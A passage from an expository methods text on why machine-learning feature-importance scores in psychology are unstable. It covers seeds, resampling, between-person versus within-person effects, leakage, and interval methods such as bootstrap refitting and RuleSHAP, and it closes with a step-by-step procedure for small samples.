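Averaging over seeds removes variation from the training procedure, but every model still learns from the same participants. Linear regression gives the same weights whatever the seed. Boosted trees also give identical rankings for every seed if each tree uses all the people and attributes, as Caraker and colleagues confirmed with 50 models. When they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the tumour data, 45 pairs of attributes became unstable, although the training sets overlapped heavily.

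In a crossed experiment, Caraker and colleagues combined seven simulated datasets with seven model seeds and measured how much of the variation in importance scores came from the datasets and how much from the seeds.

| Source of variation (sum of squares) | Single tuned model | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | 0.588 | 0.405 |
| Different model seeds | 0.636 | 0.089 |
| Remainder | 0.341 | 0.056 |

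DASH removed 86% of the variation due to seeds but only 31% of the variation due to data. Differences between datasets then made up 74% of the remaining variation. Each dataset had 5,000 cases. With 80 people, the variation due to data would be much larger.

In Anna's population, this can mislead a careful researcher. Suppose that a flexible model trained on 80 people estimates the difference between the two traits' weights as precisely as the earlier linear regression, with a standard error of 1.41 hours, and that changing the seed adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 hour. Averaging over 25 seeds reduces the seed variation to 0.2 hours but does not change the 1.41-hour standard error, so the total error falls only from 1.73 to 1.43 hours.

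The Z test compares the gap only with the variation between seeds. With 25 models, the order of the traits counts as stable whenever the average gap exceeds 0.39 hours. This happens in about 78% of samples of 80 people, even though the traits are equally important and another sample would be just as likely to produce the opposite order.

Averaging over a Rashomon set has the same limit. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) proposes it as an alternative to training models on resamples, because every model in the set fits the complete training data well, while resampling produces weaker models. But if the data from all 80 participants happen to suggest, wrongly, that impulsivity matters more, most of the good models will also rank it higher, and so will their average.

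## From a model of many people to a claim about one

More people and more models make attributions steadier, but if each person appears in the table only once, a pooled model (one trained on many people) can still learn only how people differ from each other. When such a model attributes 2 of Anna's hours to her impulsivity, it means people as impulsive as Anna put off about 2 hours more than the background sample, other scores being equal. The table has no data on whether Anna puts off more in the weeks when she is more impulsive.

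### More between people, less within each person

Suppose researchers also count the phone reminders that people set each week. The average person sets 6, and people's usual numbers have a standard deviation of 3. Each person's own number varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1. Heavy procrastinators set more reminders because they need them, so each extra reminder in a person's usual number goes with one more hour put off. But in a week when someone sets one reminder more than usual, they put off half an hour less. With m for the usual number and r for this week's number, the truth is

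hours = 10 + (m − 6) − 0.5·(r − m) + noise

The slope of a linear model given only r is the average of the two relations' slopes, weighted by their variances. This is (9·1 − 1·0.5)/(9 + 1) = 0.85, so the model predicts 10 + 0.85·(r − 6). Anna usually sets 10 reminders.

| Anna's reminders this week | Model's prediction (hours) | Attribution to reminders | Hours she really puts off, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
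| 8 | 11.7 | +1.7 | 15 |
| 10 | 13.4 | +3.4 | 14 |
| 12 | 15.1 | +5.1 | 13 |

The attribution of +3.4 hours in a normal week is a fair description of how Anna differs from other people, but it has the wrong sign as advice. If she cut her reminders from 10 to 8, the prediction would fall by 1.7 hours, while her actual hours would rise by 1 if the weekly relation is causal. The slope would still be 0.85 with a million people, and also with 50 weeks of data per person as long as the model received only r.

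Repeated measurements help if the researcher splits the attribute into each person's usual number of reminders and that week's departure from it. A linear model then recovers both relations. In a week with 12 reminders, Anna's prediction gets +4 hours from her usual number and −1 hour from the two extra reminders.

Real data contain such reversals. *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Automated Time Series Analysis* describes a study by Tennen and Affleck of people with chronic pain. Patients who reported more desirable events than others also tended to report more undesirable ones, with a correlation of 0.50. Within each patient over time, the correlation averaged −0.25, so patients tended to have fewer undesirable events on days with more desirable ones. Molenaar argued in 2004 that conclusions from differences between people generally do not carry over to changes within a person. According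 to *DTVEM-RE* (2026), which reviews this debate, Fisher and colleagues later added that larger samples alone cannot solve the problem.

### Telling people apart and telling days apart

A pooled model can score well on repeated measurements and still be useless for tracking one person over time. *Just in Time or Just a Guess?* gives an example with an overall AUC of 0.77 but an average of only 0.56 within individual people. (The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a case with the behaviour than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) Most of the model's success came from ranking people by risk, and it could barely predict when any one of them was at risk. Centring the attributes on each person's own average improved accuracy within people but could lower the overall AUC.

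The same drop appeared when researchers predicted adolescents' negative emotions from their own words. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*, pooled models accounted for 11% to 38% of the variance overall, but did significantly worse when scored on each participant separately. The 91% reported for the alcohol-lapse model also comes from comparing hours across different people, so some of it may come from distinguishing people who lapse from those who don't.

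In *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) looked at what such a model relies on. They followed 24 students for up to a year, computed 21 attributes of sleep, movement and phone use from smartphone sensors, and trained boosted trees to predict daily mood and stress. A pooled model generalised poorly. A second version, which could also adjust to each participant, gave the best balance of accuracy and stability, but most of its predictive power came from the participant's ID, so it had mainly learned who tends to feel worse. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that a model can predict well this way without learning how anyone's distress responds to a change in behaviour.

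### Four hundred forests for each person

Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*, propose a way to get "subject-specific" importance from a pooled dataset. For each person, they train a random forest on everyone else and test it on that person. If the prediction is correct, they record the forest's built-in importance scores. They repeat this up to 400 times with different seeds and combine the recorded rankings into one for that person. They then combine everyone's rankings into one for the group.

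This procedure depends very little on the person's own attributes. A forest's built-in importance describes how the forest used its training data, which don't include the person. In a dataset of 48 people, each forest trains on 47, and the training sets for any two people share 46. Suppose all 400 forests correctly classify both Anna, who is impulsive, and Clara, who is unusually focused. Anna and Clara then receive nearly the same importance ranking, although their scores push the predictions in opposite directions.

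The person can influence the result through the filter. If someone is very impulsive but not distractible, and procrastinates a lot, forests that rely mainly on impulsivity will tend to predict this correctly, while those that rely on distractibility will tend to get it wrong. Keeping only the correct forests therefore moves impulsivity up the ranking. But this information comes from a single recorded outcome. If the researchers had recorded it during an unusually diligent week, the filter would have kept the other forests. The filter also requires a known outcome, so it can't be used for a new patient who is still waiting for a diagnosis.

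The results fit this reading. The 48-person dataset had 14 people with Alzheimer's disease and 34 healthy controls. The method classified them with 100% accuracy, so the filter can have removed few forests, if any. Every individual ranking matched the group's, which Vos and colleagues present as a sign of stability. In their diabetes data, where the forests made some errors, the ranking for the one participant they show differed from the group's.

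Their case for the method is partly practical. Models trained on one patient need continual updating and more data than clinics usually have. A single forest is also a poor alternative, because its ranking changes with the seed and the validation method. In early tests, they found that SHAP and LIME were also sensitive to the seed, and slower. On the Alzheimer's data, four of the top five attributes in their ranking had been highly significant in an earlier analysis, a closer match than either of two standard validation methods produced. But that analysis used the same 48 people, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The 400 repetitions remove much of the seed's influence on the group ranking. To explain one person's prediction, however, a researcher would do better to average that person's SHAP values over the same 400 forests, since those values at least depend on the person's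 scores.

### Scoring the path through a tree

Another method does use the person's own scores. *A symbolic machine learning approach for cybersickness potential-cause estimation* (Porcino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) studies what makes people feel sick in virtual reality. Fifteen people played a racing game and 20 played a flight game for up to five minutes, calling out a number to rate their discomfort whenever it changed. The team trained decision trees on speed, acceleration, rotation, frame rate, gender, age and experience with virtual reality, leaving out one player at a time.

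To explain a prediction of discomfort, they follow the player's path down the tree and score each attribute by its height in the tree. In their example, the path passes through gender at height 3, rotation at height 2, and speed at heights 1 and 0. Dividing each attribute's score by the total of 6 gives gender 0.50, rotation 0.33 and speed 0.17. A player who takes a different branch gets different scores.

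But every path starts at the top of the tree, so in this example gender gets at least 0.50 for every player and no attribute can outrank it. The method also ignores how much each split changes the prediction. In the flight game, rotation ranked first for six of the seven participants shown (the paper's discussion counts eight). The trees were trained on largely the same players. If rotation was often at the top of these trees, some of this agreement between participants would come from the scoring rule.

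The trees were also inaccurate for new players. In the racing game, their average AUC was 0.86 on the training data but 0.51 for the players left out. In the flight game, the figures were 0.88 and 0.62. One flight player had an AUC of 0.04, so the tree almost always gave this player's comfortable moments a higher risk than the uncomfortable ones. A path through that tree cannot explain why the player felt sick. Unlike the scores from Vos and colleagues' accurate forests on the Alzheimer's data, which barely depended on the person, Porcino and colleagues' scores were personal, but they came from trees that mostly failed on new people.

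### Models trained on one person

A person-specific model is trained only on repeated measurements of one person. Each row is one occasion, and the background for an explanation is the same person's other occasions. With enough weeks of data, such a model would find Anna's slope of −0.5 and attribute −1 hour to reminders in a week when she sets 12.

Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, built such models for procrastination, loneliness and studying. They analysed the 104 of 208 enrolled students who had answered at least 40 short surveys and whose behaviour varied enough. These students averaged 57 surveys. The researchers used up to 68 attributes covering personality states, feelings, situations and time to predict what each student would report roughly four hours later. They trained an elastic net, a random forest and a simpler correlation-based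 method on the first 75% of each student's surveys and tested them on the last 25%.

For procrastination, the best-performing models had a mean accuracy of 82% to 83% and a mean AUC of about 0.70. Across the three outcomes, the mean AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.76. These figures may be too high. A typical student had about 14 test surveys, and there were six combinations of attributes to choose from. If the researchers picked each student's best combination by its score on those same surveys, as their description suggests, luck would raise the averages considerably. With 4 surveys out of 14 reporting procrastination, the best of six unrelated models that guess at random would have an average AUC of 0.72. The six combinations overlapped, so luck would raise the averages by less than this example suggests.

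The most important attributes varied greatly between students. Across all the outcomes Beck and Jackson tested, no attribute was in the top five for more than 40% of students, and markers of conscientiousness were important for only 10% to 15%. They conclude that one-size-fits-all methods of predicting and changing behaviour are "misguided at best". But rankings based on about 43 training surveys would differ between students even if procrastination worked the same way in all of them. By chance, each attribute would be in the top five for about 7% of students on average. The most common attributes were there much more often, which suggests that students have something in common. To show that the remaining differences are real differences between students, the researchers would have to find the same ranking twice in the same student.

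*Personalized machine learning of depressed mood using wearables* (Shah, Grennan and colleagues, 2021) used more data on fewer people. Fourteen young adults with moderate depression rated their mood up to four times a day for a month, and each gave about 93 ratings. For each person, the team tried seven types of model, with up to 43 attributes from ratings, a smartwatch and brain recordings, and kept the type with the lowest error in fourfold cross-validation. The predictions were off by an average of 0.77 points on a 7-point scale.

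SHAP ranked anxiety among the top five attributes for 86% of participants, diet for 71%, physical activity for 57% and sleep for 21%. Participants rated their anxiety at the same time as their mood, so its high rank does not show that anxiety predicts later mood. Brain and cognitive measures reached the top five for 29%, although the team collected them on only three days. For one participant, caffeine ranked first and was associated with better mood. Shah and colleagues caution that this is only an association, and that nobody has tested whether acting on a person's top attributes would help.

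For two participants, predicted and actual mood were not significantly correlated. One had only about 30 ratings. The other chose the happiest option nearly every time, and this person's model had the lowest error of all 14. Readers can therefore learn little from an average error unless they can compare it with the error from always predicting the person's usual answer.

More recent studies give mixed results. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* cites a study of 183 people over 40 weeks in which personalised models of depressive symptoms did better than a population model. In the study by Phanord and colleagues, person-specific models showed different patterns in different students but had limited reliability. *AdaptStress* (2026) explained stress predictions for 16 people and found that sleep measures were very consistently important, while the same bodily signal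 could have opposite effects in different people. In *Capturing naturalistic thoughts using a precision experience sampling idiographic approach*, models of people's ongoing thoughts predicted moderately well (0.21 to 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) for participants with many observations, but mostly no better than chance for those with few.

### How much one person's data can show

Fifty-seven surveys from one student contain less information than surveys from 57 students, because moods and habits persist from one survey to the next. Let a be the correlation between successive values of an attribute, and b the same for the outcome. For estimating the correlation between the two, n observations are worth roughly

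n · (1 − a·b) / (1 + a·b)

independent ones. If a and b are both 0.5, 57 surveys are worth about 34. For a slowly changing attribute with a = 0.9 and an outcome with b = 0.7, they are worth about 13. Asking more often adds less than it seems to, since closely spaced answers are more alike.

This persistence also strengthens the chance correlations that come with many attributes. With 68 unrelated attributes and 43 surveys, the strongest chance correlation would typically be about 0.4 if the surveys were independent, but about 0.5 if a and b are both 0.5.

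In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of check needed when comparing personal models. They asked people which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, with 60 choices per session and up to ten sessions over two weeks. They trained a separate random forest on each session and compared the forests' predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a baseline, they replaced the participants' answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always follows one fixed rule.

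| Average agreement between forests | First study (19 people) | Second study (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, two sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, two sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Two different people, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Two forests for the same person disagreed on about 20% of choices. Two forests for someone who always followed a fixed rule would still disagree on more than 11%, because 60 answers don't determine a forest. Boerstler and colleagues attribute the rest to people changing how they decide. Participants did change some answers when a difficult choice was repeated, but almost never when an easy one was. The fixed rule may also be easier for a forest to learn than real people's reasoning. If so, the 11% baseline is too low for real people, and they are more consistent than the table suggests.

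Forests for two different people agreed only about 6 percentage points less often than forests from separate sessions with the same person. This gap understates how much people differ, because the forests used to compare different people each learned from all of a person's sessions and so had less noise. The study compared predictions rather than importance scores. Still, if two sessions with the same person can produce forests that disagree this often, a difference between two people's rankings should be compared with the difference between sessions with the same person before anyone treats it as personal.

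### Borrowing from other people

Partial pooling is a compromise between one model for everybody and a separate model for each person. It moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the person's own data are weak. For a slope, the weight on the person's own estimate is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across people and s is the standard error of this person's estimate.

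Suppose the slopes for weekly changes in reminders average −0.5 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ben's 20 weeks of data give a slope of +0.1 with a standard error of 0.6. Partial pooling gives his own data a weight of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2, so his estimate becomes 0.2·0.1 + 0.8·(−0.5) = −0.38. If 80 weeks gave the same slope, the standard error would be 0.3, the weight 0.5 and the estimate −0.2. With 20 weeks of data per person, the average squared error across people is 0.36 for separate estimates, 0.09 for the group average and 0.072 for partial pooling.

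*DTVEM-RE* applies this idea to effects that appear after various delays. The method can give misleading estimates for unusual people. If reminders made Ben procrastinate more, with a slope of +0.4, his estimated slope from 20 weeks of data would still average −0.32. The slopes must also describe changes within people, because pulling Ben's estimate towards the between-person slope of +1 would repeat the original mistake.

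### One person's records on both sides of the test

When researchers split rows at random, the same person usually ends up in both the training and the test data. Suppose a table contains many days per person, and half of the variance in hours lies between people and half between days. Suppose also that age and height are unrelated to procrastination but together identify each participant. A flexible model can use them to learn each participant's average and so account for half of the variance in the test rows. If the researcher holds out whole people instead, the model accounts for none. SHAP gives age and height high importance either way because the model uses them, but the random split makes that importance look like a finding about procrastination.

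This leakage appears in several fields. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* found that splitting data by record significantly inflated performance. In *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*, a review of 52 studies, the median accuracy was 90% with ordinary cross-validation and 85% when models were tested on people whose data was not used in training. Only eight studies tested models the second way, and the studies differed in other ways too.

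*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* compared ways of splitting seven datasets from health apps and reached the same conclusion about inflation. It also found that a user's last answer predicts the next one reasonably well, and may do so better than the trained model. In the example from *Just in Time or Just a Guess?*, a simple baseline had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.77 for the model. If a model does worse than such a baseline, its importance ranking describes a poor predictor.

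It is sometimes acceptable for a person's records to appear in both the training and test sets. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* argues that the test should match the intended use. A model for screening new patients should be tested on people who were not in the training set. If the model will monitor people whose records are already available, the researcher should train it on their earlier records and test it on later ones, as Beck and Jackson did.

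### Averaging within each participant first

In *Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents*, Sanchis, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) show how to handle many records per person when the outcome is fixed. They used recordings of brain activity during two computer games, with 123 to 140 participants per task, to predict whether a child had been recruited as having ADHD. They cut each recording into short segments but kept all of a child's segments on the same side of every split. They also selected attributes and model settings anew within each training set.

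They explained the models with interventional TreeSHAP, using a background of one segment from each training participant so that children with long recordings would not dominate. They averaged each attribute's signed attributions within each child before taking absolute values and averaging across children. If an attribute's attribution alternates between +0.04 and −0.04 from segment to segment, this method gives it 0 for that child, whereas the usual average of absolute values gives it 0.04. The child's group doesn't change between segments, so the fluctuation cannot help explain which group the child is in.

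In one game, the best model had an AUC of 0.77 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.85). The interval is not adjusted for picking the best of many models. The same measure of how two electrodes' signals move together ranked first in all five model setups explained for that game. In the other game, accuracy was much closer to chance, and the top attributes at its three levels were selected in only 8, 12 and 10 of 15 fits.

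When a behaviour changes from week to week, averaging attributions over many weeks can cancel out the changes a researcher wants to study. Setting more reminders than usual in a week lowers Anna's predicted hours, and setting fewer raises them. These attributions average to zero over a year, although they are the only part of the explanation that concerns what happens when she sets more reminders. A study of weekly behaviour should therefore report her usual level and her weekly departures from it separately, and take absolute values of the departures before averaging.

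## Putting error bars on importance

Suppose that a linear regression on 80 people from Anna's population has learned the rule

10 + 3·x1 + x2 − x3

The two traits have equal weights of 2 in the true formula, but about one sample in six gives weights at least this uneven. Averaged over everybody, the rule gives impulsivity an overall importance of 2.4 hours instead of 1.6. An error bar should show that 2.4 could be off by this much, but whether it does depends on which kind of error it measures. An importance score can vary for four reasons.

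| Source of variation | What differs | Effect on impulsivity's overall importance |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Sampled coalitions and background cases | None if the calculation uses every coalition and the whole sample |
| People explained | The people whose attributions are averaged | Standard error of 0.13 hours with 80 people |
| People trained on | The people from whom the model learned | Standard error of 0.60 hours with 80 people |
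| Model chosen | The seed, the settings and the type of model | From 0 to 3.2 hours under the three teams' rules |

The first three rows use the true weights and a linear regression. For the rule above, an interval that accounts only for variation among the people explained would run from about 2.0 to 2.8 hours, which excludes the true value of 1.6. Across many samples of 80, such a "95%" interval would contain the true value only about a third of the time. Explaining a million more people would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true value.

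*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) similarly distinguishes explaining one fixed model from explaining a "learner". To explain a learner, researchers average the explanations of models trained on different data, so the uncertainty also includes variation from training.

### Testing ranks under approximation noise

In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker deal with approximation. A researcher can estimate the standard error of each sampled score from a single run. The test starts with the top attribute. Its null hypothesis is that some other attribute's exact score is at least as high. An ordinary comparison would be too lenient, because the top attribute was picked for having the highest estimate, so the test corrects for that selection. At the 5% level, if the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the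 top rank counts as verified when

(gap between the two scores) / √(se₁² + se₂²) > 1.96

If the top attribute passes, the second is tested against everything below it, and so on until one fails.

In the invented network with the false interaction, the exact attributions for Anna are 3, 3 and 1. A short run might estimate them as 3.2, 2.8 and 1.0, each with a standard error of 0.25. The ratio for the top two is 1.1, so the test does not verify any rank. A second version of the test, which ignores the order within the top group, would confirm that the two traits belong above sleep, since even the weaker trait is 5.1 standard errors ahead.

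More sampling can settle which of two similarly important attributes ranks higher. If single sampled contributions have a standard deviation of 1 hour, detecting a gap of 0.4 hours takes about 48 samples per attribute, and detecting a gap of 0.1 hours takes about 770. Adding samples and retesting until the result is significant inflates the error rate, so one of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms discards the samples for an undecided pair and draws a larger new set.

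They checked the tests on neural networks for five datasets, with 50 runs for each of 30 cases per dataset. With the error limit set at 5%, the tests verified a wrong ranking or a wrong top five in at most 4% of runs for any case. On German credit data, the tests verified a median of only one rank.

A verified rank is correct for one trained network. Hwang and colleagues vary the training seed and the explanation seed separately, so they can compare the variation from approximating the explanation with the variation from training a different network. They also found that a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. When one network confidently rejected a loan applicant, two explanations of that decision shared none of their top three attributes.

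### Intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini's *Confident Feature Ranking* covers the people explained. The method takes the absolute attributions of every person and compares each pair of attributes with a paired t-test. It then makes the tests stricter to allow for their number. If rank 1 is the most important, an attribute's interval runs

from 1 + (number of attributes significantly above it)
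to d − (number of attributes significantly below it)

where d is the number of attributes. With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true ranks at once, so a reader can pick out the top three afterwards without invalidating them.

These intervals are needed even when the model is fixed. On the bicycle-rental data, Neuhof and Benjamini drew 1,000 samples of 50 cases and explained the same boosted trees each time. The month and the working-day attribute ranked in one order in 69% of the samples and in the reverse order in 29%. A simpler method, which resamples the cases and takes percentiles of the resulting ranks, failed to cover the true ranks in some of their simulations. Their own method was conservative, with coverage close to 100% when the target was 90%. Goldwasser and Hooker's tests verified more ranks on the credit data because they need less correction for multiple testing.

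But "true rank" means the rank in an infinite sample explained by the same model. For the rule with weights of 3 and 1, 80 people are plenty to show that the model relies more on impulsivity. The method would give impulsivity rank 1 alone and leave distractibility and sleep sharing ranks 2 and 3. In about four out of five samples of 80, it would give impulsivity and distractibility separate ranks, although they are equally important in the population.

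### A regression table for a model's predictions

A regression table is more familiar to psychologists than a SHAP ranking. *ϕ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) produces one for any trained model that predicts a number. It selects the attributes with the highest SHAP importance and uses them to fit a linear regression to the model's predictions, not to the recorded outcomes. The table lists each attribute's importance next to its coefficient, confidence interval and p-value. It also gives the fidelity, the share of variance in the predictions that the regression reproduces, and shows how stable the coefficients are when the explained cases are resampled.

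The added columns show which attributes matter but have no clear direction. In a random forest that predicted Californian house values, median income ranked first by SHAP importance and had a coefficient of 0.78 (interval 0.76 to 0.80). Average occupancy ranked second, but its coefficient was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to 0.07). A reader who saw only the ranking might have assumed that occupancy also pushed values steadily up or down.

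The intervals account only for the sampling of the people explained. Kim and colleagues state that the intervals do not allow for the selection of attributes by SHAP, and the forest stays fixed throughout. For example, the rule with weights of 3 and 1 is already a weighted sum, so a regression on all three attributes reproduces its predictions exactly. The method then gives a fidelity of 1 and intervals of zero width, although the weight for impulsivity has a standard error of 0.75. Readers used to regression tables could easily mistake these p-values for evidence about people.

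### Refitting on resampled people

To cover the people trained on, a researcher has to train again. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one:

1. Draw 80 people from the 80 at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on them, including the selection of attributes and the choice of settings, with a new seed.
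3. Compute the importance scores for the same people and against the same background as in the original analysis, so that only the model changes.
4. Repeat this 500 times or more, and take the middle 95% of each score as its interval.

The error bars reflect variation from the choice of people in the training sample and from the random seed, but not from the type of model. Unlike split-half reliability, this method does not halve the training sample. For the regression above, the intervals for Anna's attributions would be roughly as follows.

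| Attribution for Anna (hours) | Estimate | Refitting interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 2 |
| Distractibility | 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 2 |
| Impulsivity minus distractibility | 2 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 0 |
| Both traits together | 4 | 3.1 to 4.9 | 4 |

The difference between the two weights should have its own interval, because their errors are correlated and readers can't calculate the interval from the first two rows.

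The bootstrap works better for a regression than for a flexible model fitted to few people. Each resample contains only about 51 of the 80 people, so the refitted models have less to learn from than the original. Copies of a person also distort the training, because a tree with a minimum leaf size of three can give one person their own leaf if that person was drawn three times. When the researcher chooses settings by cross-validation, copies of the same person can land on both sides of the split, which favours settings that overfit. Dividing the people into folds before resampling, or keeping all copies of a person in the same fold, avoids this.

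Resampling can't add kinds of people the study missed. About nine of the 80 have clearly different scores on the two traits, and every refit relies on those same nine. If those nine are unusual, all the refits will be wrong in the same direction. *But are you sure* (Marx et al., 2023) gives an example with two highly correlated attributes, only one of which affects the outcome. Linear models fitted to 100 subsamples consistently underestimated that attribute's importance, probably because the subsamples shared the chance errors of the dataset they came from.

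Overall importance is based on absolute values, so it is never negative, and the interval for a useless attribute will almost always exclude zero. Refitting also adds noise, which raises the estimate. For a useless attribute uncorrelated with the others, the average overall importance is 0.29 hours in the regression on 80 people and 0.41 in the refits. Signed attributions for individual people do not have this upward bias.

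Finally, the interval must come from the spread of the refits, not from the standard error of their average. Neuhof and Benjamini also build rank intervals from retrained models, but they treat each model's scores as an independent observation, which is reasonable if each model is trained on new people. With 400 refits from the same 80 people, the average weight for impulsivity would have an apparent standard error of 0.04, while its real error would still be about 0.75.

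### RuleSHAP: an interval for each person

Fitting a Bayesian model to one dataset can produce many plausible versions of the model without refitting. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) presents RuleSHAP, which uses these versions to calculate a 95% credible interval for each person's Shapley values. Such an interval contains the value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

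The model is a weighted sum of the attributes plus a set of yes-or-no rules, such as "impulsivity above 1 and sleep below 0", which capture curves and interactions. The rules come from a random forest. If the forest learned them from the same outcomes that later determine their weights, they would look more certain than they are. RuleSHAP therefore trains the forest on synthetic outcomes, made by adding random noise to an earlier forest's predictions. It removes the linear effects first, so the rules describe only what those effects leave out.

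The weights have a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most of them are close to zero and a few are large. The prior sets the overall amount of shrinkage separately for the attributes and the rules, so hundreds of useless rules do not shrink the linear effects toward zero. The fitting procedure draws 20,000 plausible sets of weights. Each set gives Anna a slightly different attribution for impulsivity, and the middle 95% of these attributions form her interval. If the interval excludes zero, the method flags impulsivity in her case.

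This approach flags a purely linear effect for everyone or for nobody, because one weight determines all of its attributions. Only the rules can make an attribute significant for Anna but not for Clara.

Spadaccini and colleagues compared RuleSHAP with two other Bayesian methods: BART, which adds up many small trees, and HorseRule, a predecessor of RuleSHAP with one shared degree of shrinkage. They simulated an outcome that depended on five attributes through linear, curved and interacting effects, with noise making up about 80% of its variance. Five other attributes were irrelevant, and a correct method should flag at most 5% of these. An early version of the paper reports results from 100 repetitions with 1,000 observations each.

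| Method | Relevant attributes flagged | Irrelevant attributes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 99.2% | 26.6% |
| HorseRule, default settings | 98.8% | 11.8% |
| HorseRule, settings similar to RuleSHAP's | 95.6% | 9.8% |
| RuleSHAP | 96.8% | 4.8% |

BART would thus flag more than one of the five irrelevant attributes per study on average. The paper's later version compares the methods with 500, 1,000 and 3,000 observations and the same 10 attributes. It shows the false-flag rates only in a plot that cuts them off at 6%, so exact figures are available only for 1,000 observations.

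None of these sample sizes is close to 100. In a related test with as few as 100 observations, RuleSHAP often missed a purely curved effect when the sample was small, because the rules needed to describe it did not emerge. The simulated attributes correlated at only 0.3, far less strongly than Anna's traits do. The intervals include uncertainty from the sample of people used for training and some of the uncertainty from the choice of rules, but not uncertainty from the choice of model type. Fitting took about 40 minutes for 300 observations and six hours for 1,000. According to *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a news item from the German research centre RC Trust, Fokkema presented the method in a keynote in September 2026 and the team was still developing it.

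Simpler methods did badly in the same paper. Spadaccini and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with five relevant and 25 irrelevant attributes, picked the eight with the highest SHAP importance and tested them in a linear regression on the same data. In the regression, 22% of the irrelevant attributes tested came out as significant. With published confidence intervals for random-forest importance, the figure was 97.5%.

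### Two tests against chance

An interval shows how precise a score is. A test against chance compares the score with the scores we would expect if there were nothing to find, so its result depends on how we define "nothing".

The broadest test shuffles the outcome. The researcher reassigns the recorded hours among people at random, reruns the whole analysis and records the accuracy on held-out people. The null hypothesis is that the outcome is unrelated to all of the attributes. With 199 shuffles, the p-value is

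p = (1 + number of shuffles with accuracy at least as high as the real one) / 200

Unlike shuffling an attribute, shuffling the outcome preserves the correlations among attributes, so it does not create people with unrealistic combinations of attributes. If each person has many rows, each person's outcomes should be kept together and swapped with another person's, because shuffling single rows would destroy the similarity within a person and understate how much importance can arise by chance.

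Researchers can also compare each attribute's importance with its scores in the shuffled data. With a linear regression on 80 people, a trait's overall importance would exceed 1.7 hours in 5% of shuffles, and sleep's would exceed 1.0 hours in 5%. The traits' threshold is higher because correlation makes their weights noisier. With a true importance of 1.6 hours, each trait would exceed its threshold less than half the time. The two traits together have an importance of 3.0 hours and a threshold of about 1.3, so the pair would almost always exceed it.

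A narrower test, which Goldwasser and Hooker list as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), removes one attribute and retrains the model. For each held-out person, the researcher subtracts the full model's squared error from the retrained model's, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. The null hypothesis is that adding the attribute to the others does not improve this type of model's predictions for new people. The standard error accounts for variation in which people are tested but treats both trained models as fixed.

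| | Importance compared with shuffled outcomes | Attribute left out |
|---|---|---|
| Useless attribute that is correlated with a useful one | Can pass, because the model uses it as a proxy | Should not pass |
| Useful attribute with a near copy in the table | Can pass, but the two share the credit | Usually fails, because the copy replaces it |

If all 80 people serve as test cases, the test would detect distractibility's contribution of 1.4 squared hours in only about a third of studies. It would nearly always detect the two traits' joint contribution of 14.4, which has a standard error of about 4.

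### A procedure for about 100 people

1. **Group the attributes and fix the analysis before training.** Put strongly overlapping attributes together on the basis of theory or earlier studies. A sample of 100 can usually show what a group contributes but not how to divide it, and fixing the groups early prevents a choice based on the results.
2. **Measure accuracy on held-out people, with linear regression as a comparison.** Repeat any selection of attributes inside each training set. If the flexible model does not predict better, explain the regression, which has fewer things to get wrong.
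3. **Shuffle the outcome at least 199 times.** If the real accuracy is not clearly better than the shuffled ones, stop there, since any ranking would describe noise.
4. **Remove the approximation noise.** Use all 100 people as the background. Ten attributes have only 1,024 coalitions, so include every one. This is the one source of variation that computing time alone can eliminate.
5. **Average the scores over about ten seeds, and repeat the analysis with a second type of model.** Averaging removes the luck of a single training run, as DASH does on a larger scale. Report the two types side by side, because an average would hide a disagreement between them.
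6. **Refit everything on 500 resamples of the people.** Average over ten seeds in each, so that the interval matches the reported score. Give intervals for the groups and for the differences between them, and report a tie where a difference includes zero. With so few people, treat these intervals as a minimum.
7. **Leave out each group and retrain.** SHAP scores can be high for a group that only repeats information in another, and this step shows whether the group adds anything of its own.
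8. **Write beside every interval which sources of variation it covers.** Otherwise readers will take a narrow interval for one fixed model as evidence about people in general.

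## From importance to an explanation of behaviour

Even with a sound error bar, an importance score describes only a model's predictions. Most readers of such scores want to know why people put off work, skip exercise or recover in therapy. To answer that from a score, they need further assumptions about the model, the measurements and the causes involved.

### The prediction-explanation fallacy

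In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) describes the mistake of using a model optimised for prediction as an explanation without considering what was sacrificed for predictive accuracy. Explanation here includes accurate description as well as causes, so researchers who only study which traits are associated with procrastination can also commit the fallacy.

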